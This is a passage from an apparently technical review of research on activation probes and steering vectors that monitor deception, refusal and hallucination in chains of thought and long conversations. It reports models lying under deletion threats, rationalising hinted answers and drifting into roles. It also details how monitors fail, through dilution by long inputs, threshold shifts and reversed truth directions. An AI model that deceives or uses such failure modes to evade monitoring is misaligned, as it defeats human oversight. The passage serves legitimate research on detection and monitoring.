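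Wording is a serious confound in these tests. Of the 139 lies from this model, 125 were denials of knowledge, and a rule that flags every such denial without using activations reached an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." At the middle layer of Llama, their directions, built from role-play by deceptive and honest characters, separated these lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did.

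They had more success with a direction for knowledge, which they found by placing the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then taking the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. A similar method could help with a chain of thought, since placing the same sentence at several points in the reasoning would keep differences in wording from being mistaken for drift.

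There may also be many usable directions for the same kind of lie. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what was left. They found about 20 directions encoding deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Some of these may track wording or topic, but if one direction fails later in a text, others may still work. They also report accuracies above 90% in reasoning models, compared with 70% to 80% in their larger chat counterparts, so training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make its deception harder to detect.

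These results matter for drift because the kind of deception can change within a single chain of thought. A model might first plan to conceal a fact and later invent a detail to support the concealment. A probe for concealment could then miss the invented detail, even if the direction for each kind of deception stays fixed.

### A deception vector in a reasoning model

In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) extracted and tested deception vectors in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. They gave it true and false statements with a system prompt that threatened deletion if it revealed the truth. It lied at least 60% of the time in every category of statement. To get the vector, they took activations at the last prompt token, subtracted those for a neutral prompt from those for the threatening prompt, and used the main axis of the differences.

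They also used the vector as a detector, by measuring the cosine between it and the activation at the last prompt token. The detector was up to 89% accurate, but this is weak evidence about deception during reasoning, because the model hadn't written anything yet. The detector may not have detected deception at all. The test compared the threatening prompt with one that merely allowed the model to lie. In the steering experiment, the second prompt led to no lies when steering was off, so a detector could do well by recognising the threat.

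In the steering experiment, Wang and colleagues added the vector at layers 39 to 55 to every prompt token and then to every token the model generated, including its chain of thought. On the prompt that allowed lying, the share of lies rose from 0% to 40%, and 8% of responses broke the required format.

Wang and colleagues don't describe a control with a random vector, which would be important because the questions had yes-or-no answers. A vector that merely scrambled the model's answers would make about half of them false. The steered chains do discuss whether to lie, but the prompt had already raised that possibility.

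In two published examples, the steered model ends its reasoning by deciding to say truthfully that Malawi is a country and that a bat is a mammal, but then answers "No" both times. Steering continued during the answer, so the vector may have affected the answer directly. If so, a vector from the prompt can still affect behaviour after a long chain of thought. Yang and colleagues found such a direct effect in their refusal experiment when they kept the original chain in place. A researcher could test for it in deception by adding the vector only after the end-of-thinking tokens and comparing its effect with that of random vectors.

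In another experiment, QwQ-32B played professionals who secretly harm their clients, and a second language model scored QwQ-32B's dishonesty from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.70 when the prompt allowed lying and 0.53 when it demanded honesty. Adding an honesty vector taken from the last prompt token lowered the average from 0.70 to 0.59, about two thirds of the effect of the written instruction. Subtracting the vector raised it to 0.83. Because the score moved in both directions, the effect is harder to attribute to general damage to the model, although a comparison with a random vector would again be useful.

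### Motivated reasoning before and after the chain

A chain of thought can also mislead when the model follows a hint but presents the answer as its own conclusion. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied this in two chat models and in Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer A. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, aligned if it would have chosen that answer anyway, and resistant if it kept a different one.

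Probes at the last position before the chain predicted, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, which responses would be motivated. As in Luikham's study, decoding was deterministic, so the prompt fixed the outcome, but a probe could only partly recover it. These probes were nonlinear and beat linear ones most clearly before the chain, so a single direction would usually have done worse.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether separate probes along the chain could identify the hinted answer. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the chain, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 at the end. Each position had its own probe, so a rotating direction can't explain the dip. King and Dehaene call this pattern reactivation.

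The model may not have represented the hint in the middle of the chain, since it could still retrieve the hint from the prompt through attention. The greater variety of tokens there may also have made probing harder. *Reasoning Theater* similarly found that probes combining many tokens could predict an answer that linear probes on single tokens mostly missed.

The high accuracy at both ends of the chain doesn't show that the same direction works at both, because Mirtaheri and Belkin did not report testing the probe from the start of the chain at the end. Identifying the hinted answer also doesn't show that the hint influenced the model, since the probes at the end of the chain could often identify that answer even when the model had rejected it.

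To detect the influence, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to distinguish motivated from aligned responses. Probes applied before the chain did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole chain, the question and the answer. Probes applied at the end of the chain did better, clearly in Qwen and Gemma and slightly in Llama. But the comparison favoured the probes because, for two of the three kinds of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin had removed chains that mentioned the hint, which are the easiest cases for a reader of the text.

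Cooney and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in reasoning models trained to lie. According to Al Zami and colleagues' summary, detectors based on activations got much worse on these models, while a language model that read the chain of thought remained accurate. These models were larger, with 27 billion parameters, and Cooney and colleagues had verified that they still held the beliefs they denied. Whether a probe beats a reader of the text probably depends on how explicit the deception is in the chain of thought and how closely it matches the probe's training data.

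### Decisions to deceive that change during reasoning

A deception probe may stop firing partway through a chain of thought because the model has become less likely to deceive. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as whether to correct a manager who praises the user for a colleague's work. They compared the choices models made immediately with those they made after reasoning. Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely in several model families, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Most of the experiments used chat models that had been asked to reason, but some used reasoning models.

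Yuan and colleagues also forced Gemma 3 4B to choose after every sentence of its reasoning. On dilemmas where reasoning changed the choice, the model switched back and forth between honest and deceptive choices, and its runs of deceptive choices were shorter than its runs of honest ones. They balanced the sample between changes towards honesty and changes towards deception, so the difference isn't just due to the model being honest more often.

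They conclude that deception is less stable than honesty and occupies narrower regions of the activation space. Part of their evidence is that deceptive recommendations changed more often when they sampled the model again. This result follows from arithmetic whenever honest answers are more common. If $p$ is the chance of an honest answer on a dilemma, the chances that a second sample differs from the first are

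$$\text{flip}_{\text{deceptive}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]}, \qquad \text{flip}_{\text{honest}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

The two flip rates have the same numerator, so if 80% of answers are honest, deceptive answers must flip four times as often, whatever the shape of the activation space. The experiments with forced choices and with noise added to activations are better evidence for the geometric account. In Gemma 3 12B, moving gradually from one honest answer's activations to another's never dropped the answer's probability below one half, but moving between two deceptive answers did so in 16% of cases. The smaller Qwen model showed no such difference without added noise.

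Deceptive recommendations were only partly predictable from the text. Gemini 3 Flash predicted Gemma 3 27B's choice from its reasoning, with any sentence that revealed the choice removed. It identified about 97% of the chains that ended in honesty and 53% of those that ended in deception. Yuan and colleagues describe the second figure as no better than chance, but the text clearly contained some information about the outcome. Gemini wrongly flagged only about 3% of the honest chains as deceptive, so in a balanced sample, about 95% of its predictions of deception would be correct.

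A study of deception probes would need an independent label of the model's current decision. Yuan and colleagues did not train probes, but their forced choices could provide that label. The dilemmas would have to change, because the model was advising a user to deceive someone else. It can do that without deceiving the user, so a probe for the model's own lies might correctly give it a low score throughout.

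## Directions whose meaning reverses as context builds up

In conversations, mainly with the chat model Gemma 3 27B, Lampinen and colleagues found that high scores on a truth probe sometimes came to mark false answers instead of true ones. This contradicts the assumption behind using such a probe on a long text, that a high score means "true" from beginning to end. The finding is the clearest published case of a reversal, but it comes from conversations, not chains of thought.

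They used yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the correct answer. They presented each question with both possible answers, as if the model had already replied, and recorded the activations at the "Yes" or "No" token. They then trained a logistic probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. To test the probe later in a conversation, they appended a question and answer to the text so far, so the kind of token was always the same and only the text before it changed.

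Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concerned the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

### The margin score

Write $\phi(q, a)$ for the probe's weighted sum, including the offset, when the model has just given answer $a$ to question $q$. With $a_i^+$ for the factual answer to question $i$ and $a_i^-$ for the other one, the margin score is

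$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

Suppose a probe gives these scores on two invented questions about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions:

| Question | Factual answer, before | Other answer, before | Factual answer, after | Other answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? | 3 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Can a chakra replace a kidney? | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

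The margin is $5 + 3 = 8$ before the conversation and $-3 + 1 = -2$ afterwards. The probe still ranks the answers to one of the questions correctly after the conversation, so a negative margin doesn't mean that the ranking has reversed for every question.

The margin divided by the number of questions is the gap between the two class averages along the probe. A shift in the offset cancels out because it moves both answers equally. The margin does not account for scatter, so its sign is easier to interpret than its size.

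### Opposite day

In a simple test, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of each real answer. Two examples follow, including one where the model says the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. Before this exchange, a probe trained without such context cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. Its margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, and both results appeared in Qwen3 14B as well.

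These probes may always have measured which answer the model is supposed to give, rather than which answer is true. In ordinary training data the two are the same, because a chat model normally tries to answer truthfully. On opposite day the model is supposed to give the false answer, and the probes followed that answer.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a more robust probe by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by factual truth. A direction that only tracked the expected answer would misclassify these added examples. The team used this probe in its experiments on longer conversations.

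### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

In one conversation, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, which a language model scripted, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both texts as if Gemma had produced them.

In both conversations, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly in place. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. These are the percentages it got right:

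| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The margin reversed in much the same way when Gemma generated its own side of the consciousness conversation, so replaying the text didn't cause the reversal.

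The choice of layer may help explain why generic facts stayed stable, because the researchers chose it partly by how well the probe handled generic questions inside these conversations. But the pattern held across the later layers. It also depended on the method. Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for consistent scores on opposite answers, often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on generic questions.

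The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model is also worse at using context, so size itself may not be the cause. The Qwen model answered the consciousness questions at chance even without context, so the researchers could not test it on the longer conversations.

### Arguments, stories and corrections

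In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. When the user asked for science fiction and the model wrote about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more.

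The shift is also partly reversible. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a user message revealing that the conversation was an evaluation and asking the model to report any problems with its replies. After the model criticized its replies, the margin for chakra questions moved part of the way back towards the correct answers. The margin for generic questions got worse, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

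### Steering that pushes the other way

Steering can't change an answer the model has already given, so Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe for steering at the token just before the answer. It predicted whether the answer to a generic question was "yes". They again included opposite-day examples.

With no prior conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes", as expected. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no". After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

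One possible explanation is that the direction encodes "the claim in this question is true" throughout, and the model's role determines how it uses that signal. After the chakras conversation, the model got every chakra question wrong, so a signal that a claim is true could have produced a "no". After the consciousness conversation, its answers were only partly reversed. Two conversations are too few to test this explanation, and the experiment has no reported comparison with random vectors. It also used a different direction at a different token, so it doesn't show whether the direction behind the margin scores affects behaviour.

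### A new encoding or a new role

The conversation may have changed how the model encodes factuality, so that the old direction now has the opposite meaning. Or the direction may always have encoded what the model's current role would assert, and the conversation changed the role.

The results favour a change of role over a change in the encoding. A change in the encoding would have to reverse the results for the chakra questions but not for the question about sound in a vacuum, in the same conversation and at the same kind of token. In the scripted argument, it would also have to reverse again with each change of speaker. A change of role easily explains both results. A spiritual guide has unusual views about chakras but no reason to be wrong about sound, and two debaters disagree about the topic of their debate. Someone who writes an openly fictional story doesn't have to believe it, which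 fits the weak effect of stories. Lampinen and colleagues also consider their findings consistent with role-play.

This explanation fits the sturdier probe less well, because its training penalised any direction that simply tracked what the model would output, yet it still reversed in the longer conversations. It may track what the current character believes. Someone playing opposite day knows the right answer but gives a different one, whereas the spiritual guide presumably believes its own claims.

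If so, the problem is what the probe measures, not a rotation of the direction. In the invented example, the margin after the conversation was $-2$ with the answers labelled by the facts. If the character disagrees with the facts on both questions, labelling the answers by the character's views changes the margin to $+2$, so there is no reversal under those labels. The model changed its role, and the probe correctly registered the change. A monitor meant to detect falsehoods still fails, but resetting its threshold or looking for a rotated copy of the direction wouldn't fix it.

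Training a new probe only on chakra questions at the end of the conversation wouldn't fix the problem either. On those questions, the truth is the opposite of the character's views, so the new probe could use the old direction with its sign flipped, and it would misclassify the generic facts. A better test would be to train one probe on both kinds of question inside the conversation. If that probe worked on held-out questions of both kinds, the truth would still be available separately from the role. The published experiments don't include this test.

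### Truth probes under assigned roles

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using roles assigned by a single system prompt. They gave three models 15 personas who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and presented true and false answers under the same persona prompt.

In Llama 3.3 70B, several existing probes ranked the answers backwards when all of them came with the persona prompt. One probe, which involves asking the model whether it has just lied, had an AUROC of 0.90 when each answer came with its original prompt but 0.33 with the persona prompt. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, labelling each answer by whether it was factually correct,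 and it reached 0.976 under the persona prompts. A fixed direction therefore still separated true answers from false ones, and the failed probes had been tracking something else.

Obedience is one likely candidate. In a separate test, the wrong answers followed a formatting instruction and the right answers broke it. All but one of the existing probes scored below 0.4, and that one often scored backwards on the other tests.

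The new probe's training resembles the opposite-day training of the more robust probe, and both studies included Gemma 3 27B. Yet one probe still worked after a change of role, while the other reversed. The difference could come from the length of the conversation, the training data or the choice of token, since von Klinski and colleagues took activations at the end of the reply. They leave long conversations to future work.

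Some evidence counts against the idea that truth directions generally follow the role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model adopted the identity in every test. A truth probe scored falsehoods the figure would have believed slightly higher than matched falsehoods the figure would have rejected, but did not score them as true. The direction separating these two kinds of falsehood was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. An explicit instruction to play Darwin may work more like a story than a conversation in which the model gradually takes on a role.

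A truth probe can also track something other than truth in ordinary conversations. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to recognise correct first answers to short questions, then applied it unchanged after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores rose when the model kept a wrong answer or switched to the right one, and fell when it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model sticks with an answer rather than whether the answer is true. An offset shift between the two turns could explain some of the rises but not the falls. The pattern held on new questions in Qwen2.5-7B but not in four other models.

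### Other changes as context grows

An earlier paper, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), reports that in four language models, even context irrelevant to a sentence's truth noticeably changed the sentence's position along the directions found by truth probes.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how activations change as a text gets longer. The estimated number of dimensions occupied by the activations at each position grew steadily along the text, and the correlations between activations depended on their positions in the text. The previous 500 tokens' activations accounted for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into separate concepts, rely on the implicit assumptions that the concepts at each token are independent of those at earlier tokens and that the number of concepts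 per token stays about the same.

The researchers built an alternative that separates each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. In chat transcripts, the predictable part changed smoothly and distinguished the user's words from the assistant's. This slowly changing part could plausibly represent a persistent role, but the study didn't test this. It also measured only representation drift, not whether any safety direction changes.

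Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about roles in *The Assistant Axis*. They averaged the activations of three chat models across 275 roles, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant, and subtracted the result from the average for the models' usual assistant behaviour. A model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, shows how close the model is to its default role.

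In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI, which is also the subject of the consciousness conversation. Their state changed along a fixed direction, which supports the role explanation by showing that models can leave their default role without being told to. However, Lu and colleagues did not measure factuality during these conversations.

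A model's position on the axis depended largely on the latest user message. A numerical summary of that message's meaning accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. A longer conversation may therefore matter mainly because of what the user says in it.

Other directions kept their sign as conversations grew. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for a model's apparent wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. From the second to the tenth turn, the probes still separated conversations in which the researchers had told the model to be at one extreme from those in which they had told it to be at the other. The separation had the right sign in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and was statistically significant in 31.

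A direction can also rotate without reversing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied a direction for whether a request leaves out details that the model needs. In a Granite model, this direction rotated by about 81 degrees (a cosine of 0.15) between single questions and longer conversations. Yet a probe trained on single questions had an AUROC of 0.789 in the conversations. With the model's replies removed, the rotation was 79 degrees and the AUROC was 0.829, so the replies contributed only slightly to the rotation. Position in the conversation predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.934, which makes all of these results harder to interpret.

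### From conversations to chains of thought

A chain of thought is also context, and the model may adopt a stance in it. If the model writes that a request is "clearly for a novel" and continues on that basis, the effect might resemble that of a conversation that draws it into a role. The scripted argument suggests that such a change can happen within a single message. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) reports that activations differ sharply between the start and end of reasoning, mainly because of the chain's content rather than the extra computation. But this is again representation drift and doesn't show that a direction has changed its meaning.

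The reversal may not carry over to a chain of thought. Lampinen and colleagues tested no reasoning traces and only a few conversations, most of them extreme. Lu and colleagues used no models trained to reason and switched off Qwen's thinking mode. A chain of thought also contains no user messages, which had the strongest influence on the Assistant Axis. And a model that weighs arguments for and against a request may be more like the author of a story than a debater, because it can write out a position without adopting it.

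The conversation experiments did not test refusal or deception directions either, and a change of role would affect them differently. A refusal probe should predict what the model will do, so a direction that changes with the current role might be suitable. A harmfulness probe should give a dangerous request the same score whatever role the model is playing. The reversal of the ethics probe on opposite day is therefore a reason to worry about harmfulness probes, though Lampinen and colleagues did not report a more robust version of the ethics probe. For deception, the result depends on whose beliefs define a lie. A character who sincerely believes in chakras isn't lying by its own standards, but it still misinforms the user.

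The same method would work in a reasoning model. A researcher could cut a chain of thought at several points, append "Is this request harmful?" with each possible answer, and calculate the margin at each cut. Appending generic questions at the same cuts would show whether the probe had failed in general or only on the subject of the reasoning. The question might itself make the model abandon the stance it had taken, a problem Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiments.

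## Building probes that hold across positions

Training a probe on reasoning tokens addresses both rotation and an offset shift between prompt and chain, because it fits the probe's direction and threshold to the reasoning itself. It can't help with fading, because a probe can't detect a decision that the model hasn't made yet. A single probe for the whole chain still has to work at many positions.

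### Training on reasoning tokens

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would answer a harmful request safely. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from there, which gave an independent label for its decision at that point. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation at the final token of a sentence, reduced to 50 dimensions.

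They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of safe answers it finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are right. For s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, the probe's F1 was 0.69 to 0.74 on three sets of harmful requests. GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text of the chain of thought, scored 0.51 to 0.55. ModernBERT, a small text classifier fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.32 to 0.65.

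The probe's lead is smaller when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on ranking, than by F1, which depends on the threshold. Chan and colleagues used the ranking measure on one of the three sets, with five models. The probe was clearly ahead in two. In the other three, off-the-shelf classifiers for harmful text, applied to the chain, ranked the runs about as well or better (0.61 against the probe's 0.54 for the distilled Llama model). Some of the probe's F1 advantage in those three models therefore comes from having a threshold suited to the task.

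Chan and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer between positions in the chain. They trained one set of probes on complete chains and applied them to partial ones, and trained another set for each combination of sentences already written and sentences still to come. The probes trained on complete chains did better, which is hard to explain if the direction rotates much along the chain. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the other probes had to learn from answers up to 50 sentences away, which are noisier labels than an immediate answer.

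The transferred probes' F1 rose from about 0.5 before any reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.8 at the end. The same rise would occur without any drift if the models reached their decisions at different points in different chains. The models had also received no safety training for their reasoning, and refusal was the only behaviour tested.

Probes do not always work best on reasoning tokens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would emit a marker linked to recognising a test. The best probe was at the template token just before the reasoning, with a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Probes deeper in the reasoning scored near chance on two benchmarks, but some reached about 0.70 on another.

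### Vectors from single sentences

In *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025) labelled individual sentences rather than whole runs. Labelling a whole run as "refusal" mislabels every sentence in which the model is doing something else. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label about 52,000 sentences from four reasoning models, giving each sentence up to three of 20 behaviours, such as stating a legal concern or intending to refuse. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens and took the difference in means between sentences with and without that behaviour.

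This corrects wrong labels, which can look like drift, but because the labels come from the text, the vectors may only detect wording. Chacón Menke and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the vectors detect behaviour that the model doesn't put into words. Their main evidence for detection is how far each vector separates the labelled sentences, along with token-by-token plots for two prompts. In one plot, the vector for flagging a prompt as harmful scored high over the first tokens of reasoning about a gift for a ten-year-old. They suggest that the model screens every request at the start, but an offset shift at the start of the chain would look the same.

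Such vectors can also encode position. If models usually restate the request early and plan an answer late, a probe can partly recognise a behaviour by how far into the chain it occurs. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) applies two checks for this to probes for kinds of reasoning step. The first is a classifier given only which of 50 equal intervals of the chain a token falls in. The second tests the probe only among passages from the same fifth of the chain. Position alone helped predict the kind of step, but the activation probes did better for every kind in all three models, and the kinds of step remained distinguishable within each fifth.

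### Pooling over many tokens

A probe that scores one token fails whenever that token happens not to carry the signal. Pooling combines the scores of many tokens. With $n$ tokens, mean pooling gives them all equal weight:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

Attention pooling learns a second vector $q$ that determines how much each token counts:

$$s_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,(w \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot x_k}}.$$

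Both help when the signal appears at some points in the chain of thought and not others. Attention pooling can also handle some rotation by giving weight only to tokens where the probe's direction works.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared these methods in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. One task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, where the model's advice could have serious consequences. They trained probes on short synthetic prompts and tested them on real multi-turn conversations. Every probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on the real conversations. The probes that used all tokens did best, with 0.774 for a mean-pooled logistic probe, 0.755 for attention pooling and 0.737 for a mean-pooled difference in means. The two last-token probes scored 0.687 and 0.686.

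The ranking reversed for sycophancy, where a last-token probe scored highest, at 0.879. The replies followed a fixed template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference. The best pooling method therefore depends on where the evidence is in the text. This may be why the choice of tokens made so little difference to deception probes on short factual replies.

An attention probe for a chain of thought also has to work before the chain is finished. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on chains cut off at random lengths, then applied them at every point. When probes trained on the easier MMLU questions were tested on graduate-level science questions, their confidence stayed close to their accuracy, and further training on 20 of the harder questions hardly improved accuracy. The probes transferred unusually well, but this result concerns multiple-choice answers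 rather than refusal or deception.

### The current sentence and the chain so far

A monitor that averages over everything written so far reacts slowly, because after 2,000 tokens a new 20-token sentence contributes only 1% of the average. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scores. One estimates whether the current sentence introduces a false or unsupported claim, and the other estimates whether such claims dominate the reasoning so far.

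For the sentence score, they average only over the sentence's own $L$ tokens and give later tokens more weight, because those tokens' activations can draw on more of the sentence:

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e^{w_k}}\, x_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{j-1}{L-1}.$$

The last token gets about 2.7 times as much weight as the first. Compared with a uniform average over the whole chain so far, this weighting raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88 in a Llama chat model, from 0.81 to 0.87 in a Qwen chat model, and from 0.90 to 0.93 in the distilled Llama reasoning model.

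That comparison both drops the earlier sentences and reweights the tokens within the current one. When Lu and colleagues compared five ways of averaging at different points in the Llama chat model's chains, the AUROC of all five fell from about 0.89 in the first third to about 0.82 in the last. The evidence for leaving out earlier sentences is therefore stronger than the evidence against weighting tokens equally within a sentence.

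Their score for the chain so far also uses the sentence score, and it can fall again if the model corrects itself. Averaged over all sentences, its AUROC was about 0.01 higher than the uniform average's. At the final sentence, the gain was 0.12 in the Llama chat model but 0.02 and 0.01 in the other two models. Uniform averaging hurts performance more when the target is the current sentence than when it is the overall state of the reasoning.

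A refusal monitor could also score the current sentence separately from where the chain is heading. Quoting a dangerous request might then raise the sentence's harmfulness score without changing the score for the chain's direction.

### From short inputs to very long ones

Length alone can ruin a pooled score, even if each token's activation remains equally informative. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 10,000 tokens, mean pooling gives −0.98, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless text. If an attention probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one ($e^5$), its score for the same text is about 1.1. In a text of a million tokens, the ordinary tokens outweigh the harmful ones and the attention probe's score falls to −0.96.

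*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports this failure on real inputs. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts for both training and setting the thresholds. They then tested the probes on requests placed before, after or between software repositories, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

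| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The fourth probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest average, which distant text can't dilute. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

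Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because each extra window is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless window has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding it, about 1% of harmless texts with 1,000 windows will trigger an alarm, and nearly all those with a million windows will. Another probe in the study, which took a maximum over single tokens, flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

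The results in the first two rows may partly reflect the choice of thresholds. Those probes almost never flagged a harmless long prompt, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks. The tests also covered only inputs, not text that Gemini wrote. An attack request is a compact passage that stands out in a short window, whereas a decision to deceive might show up only as weak signs spread over a long chain of thought.

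### Resetting the threshold by position

The cheapest remedy leaves the probe alone and gives each stretch of the chain its own threshold. For a stretch $b$, such as tokens 1,000 to 1,500, a researcher collects the scores of harmless runs and sets

$$\theta_b = \text{the 99th percentile of harmless scores in stretch } b,$$

so that 1% of harmless runs raise an alarm there. If an offset shift adds the same amount to every score in the stretch, it adds that amount to $\theta_b$ too, and the monitor makes the same decisions as before.

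After a rotation or a reversal, the new threshold restores the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. In this example, scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the original threshold is 2.33.

| Change by token 1,000 | Harmless average | Harmful average | Harmless flagged at 2.33 | New threshold | Harmful caught at new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 1% | 2.33 | 95% |
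| Offset shift | 2 | 6 | 37% | 4.33 | 95% |
| Offset shift and full rotation | 2 | 2 | 37% | 4.33 | 1% |
| Reversal | 4 | 0 | 95% | 6.33 | almost none |

Recalibrating a monitor on harmless runs is convenient because ordinary traffic supplies plenty of them. But if the safety direction reversed, the monitor would still raise the expected number of false alarms while missing nearly every harmful run. Detecting this requires labelled harmful runs from the same part of the chain of thought.

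Lu and colleagues' results suggest that large offset shifts occur within a chain. At a fixed threshold, their sentence probes on the Llama chat model caught about a third of the errors in the first third of the chain and over 80% in the last third, even though AUROC fell. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that were errors, stayed near 0.75, while accuracy fell from about 0.89 to 0.74. These figures imply that the share of correct sentences wrongly flagged rose from about 2% to about 34%. If the scores are roughly normal, those of both correct and incorrect sentences rose by more than one standard deviation, and the gap between their means shrank from about 1.7 to 1.3 standard deviations.

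This shift isn't necessarily a fault, because errors were much more common late in the chain and a probe gains accuracy by scoring late sentences higher. A monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate would still need a higher threshold there. On the same assumption, holding false alarms at 2% in the last third would cut the share of errors caught from about 80% to about 20%. Raising the threshold removes the extra false alarms, but it can't restore the probe's lost ability to tell errors from other sentences.

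Setting a separate threshold for each stretch also lets false alarms accumulate. With 20 independent stretches and a 1% false alarm rate on each, about 18% of harmless runs would raise at least one alarm. It is safer to calibrate one threshold on the highest score in each harmless run, after subtracting the harmless average for each stretch. The stretches should be measured in tokens, because the chain's final length isn't known during generation.

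Some systems set a probe's threshold according to how much risk the user will accept. *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes one called Thought Calibration, which decides when a model can stop reasoning and lets the user choose a tolerable risk of stopping wrongly. The system averages the probe's scores over several consecutive steps and compares the average with the threshold.

### Does a probe add anything to reading the text?

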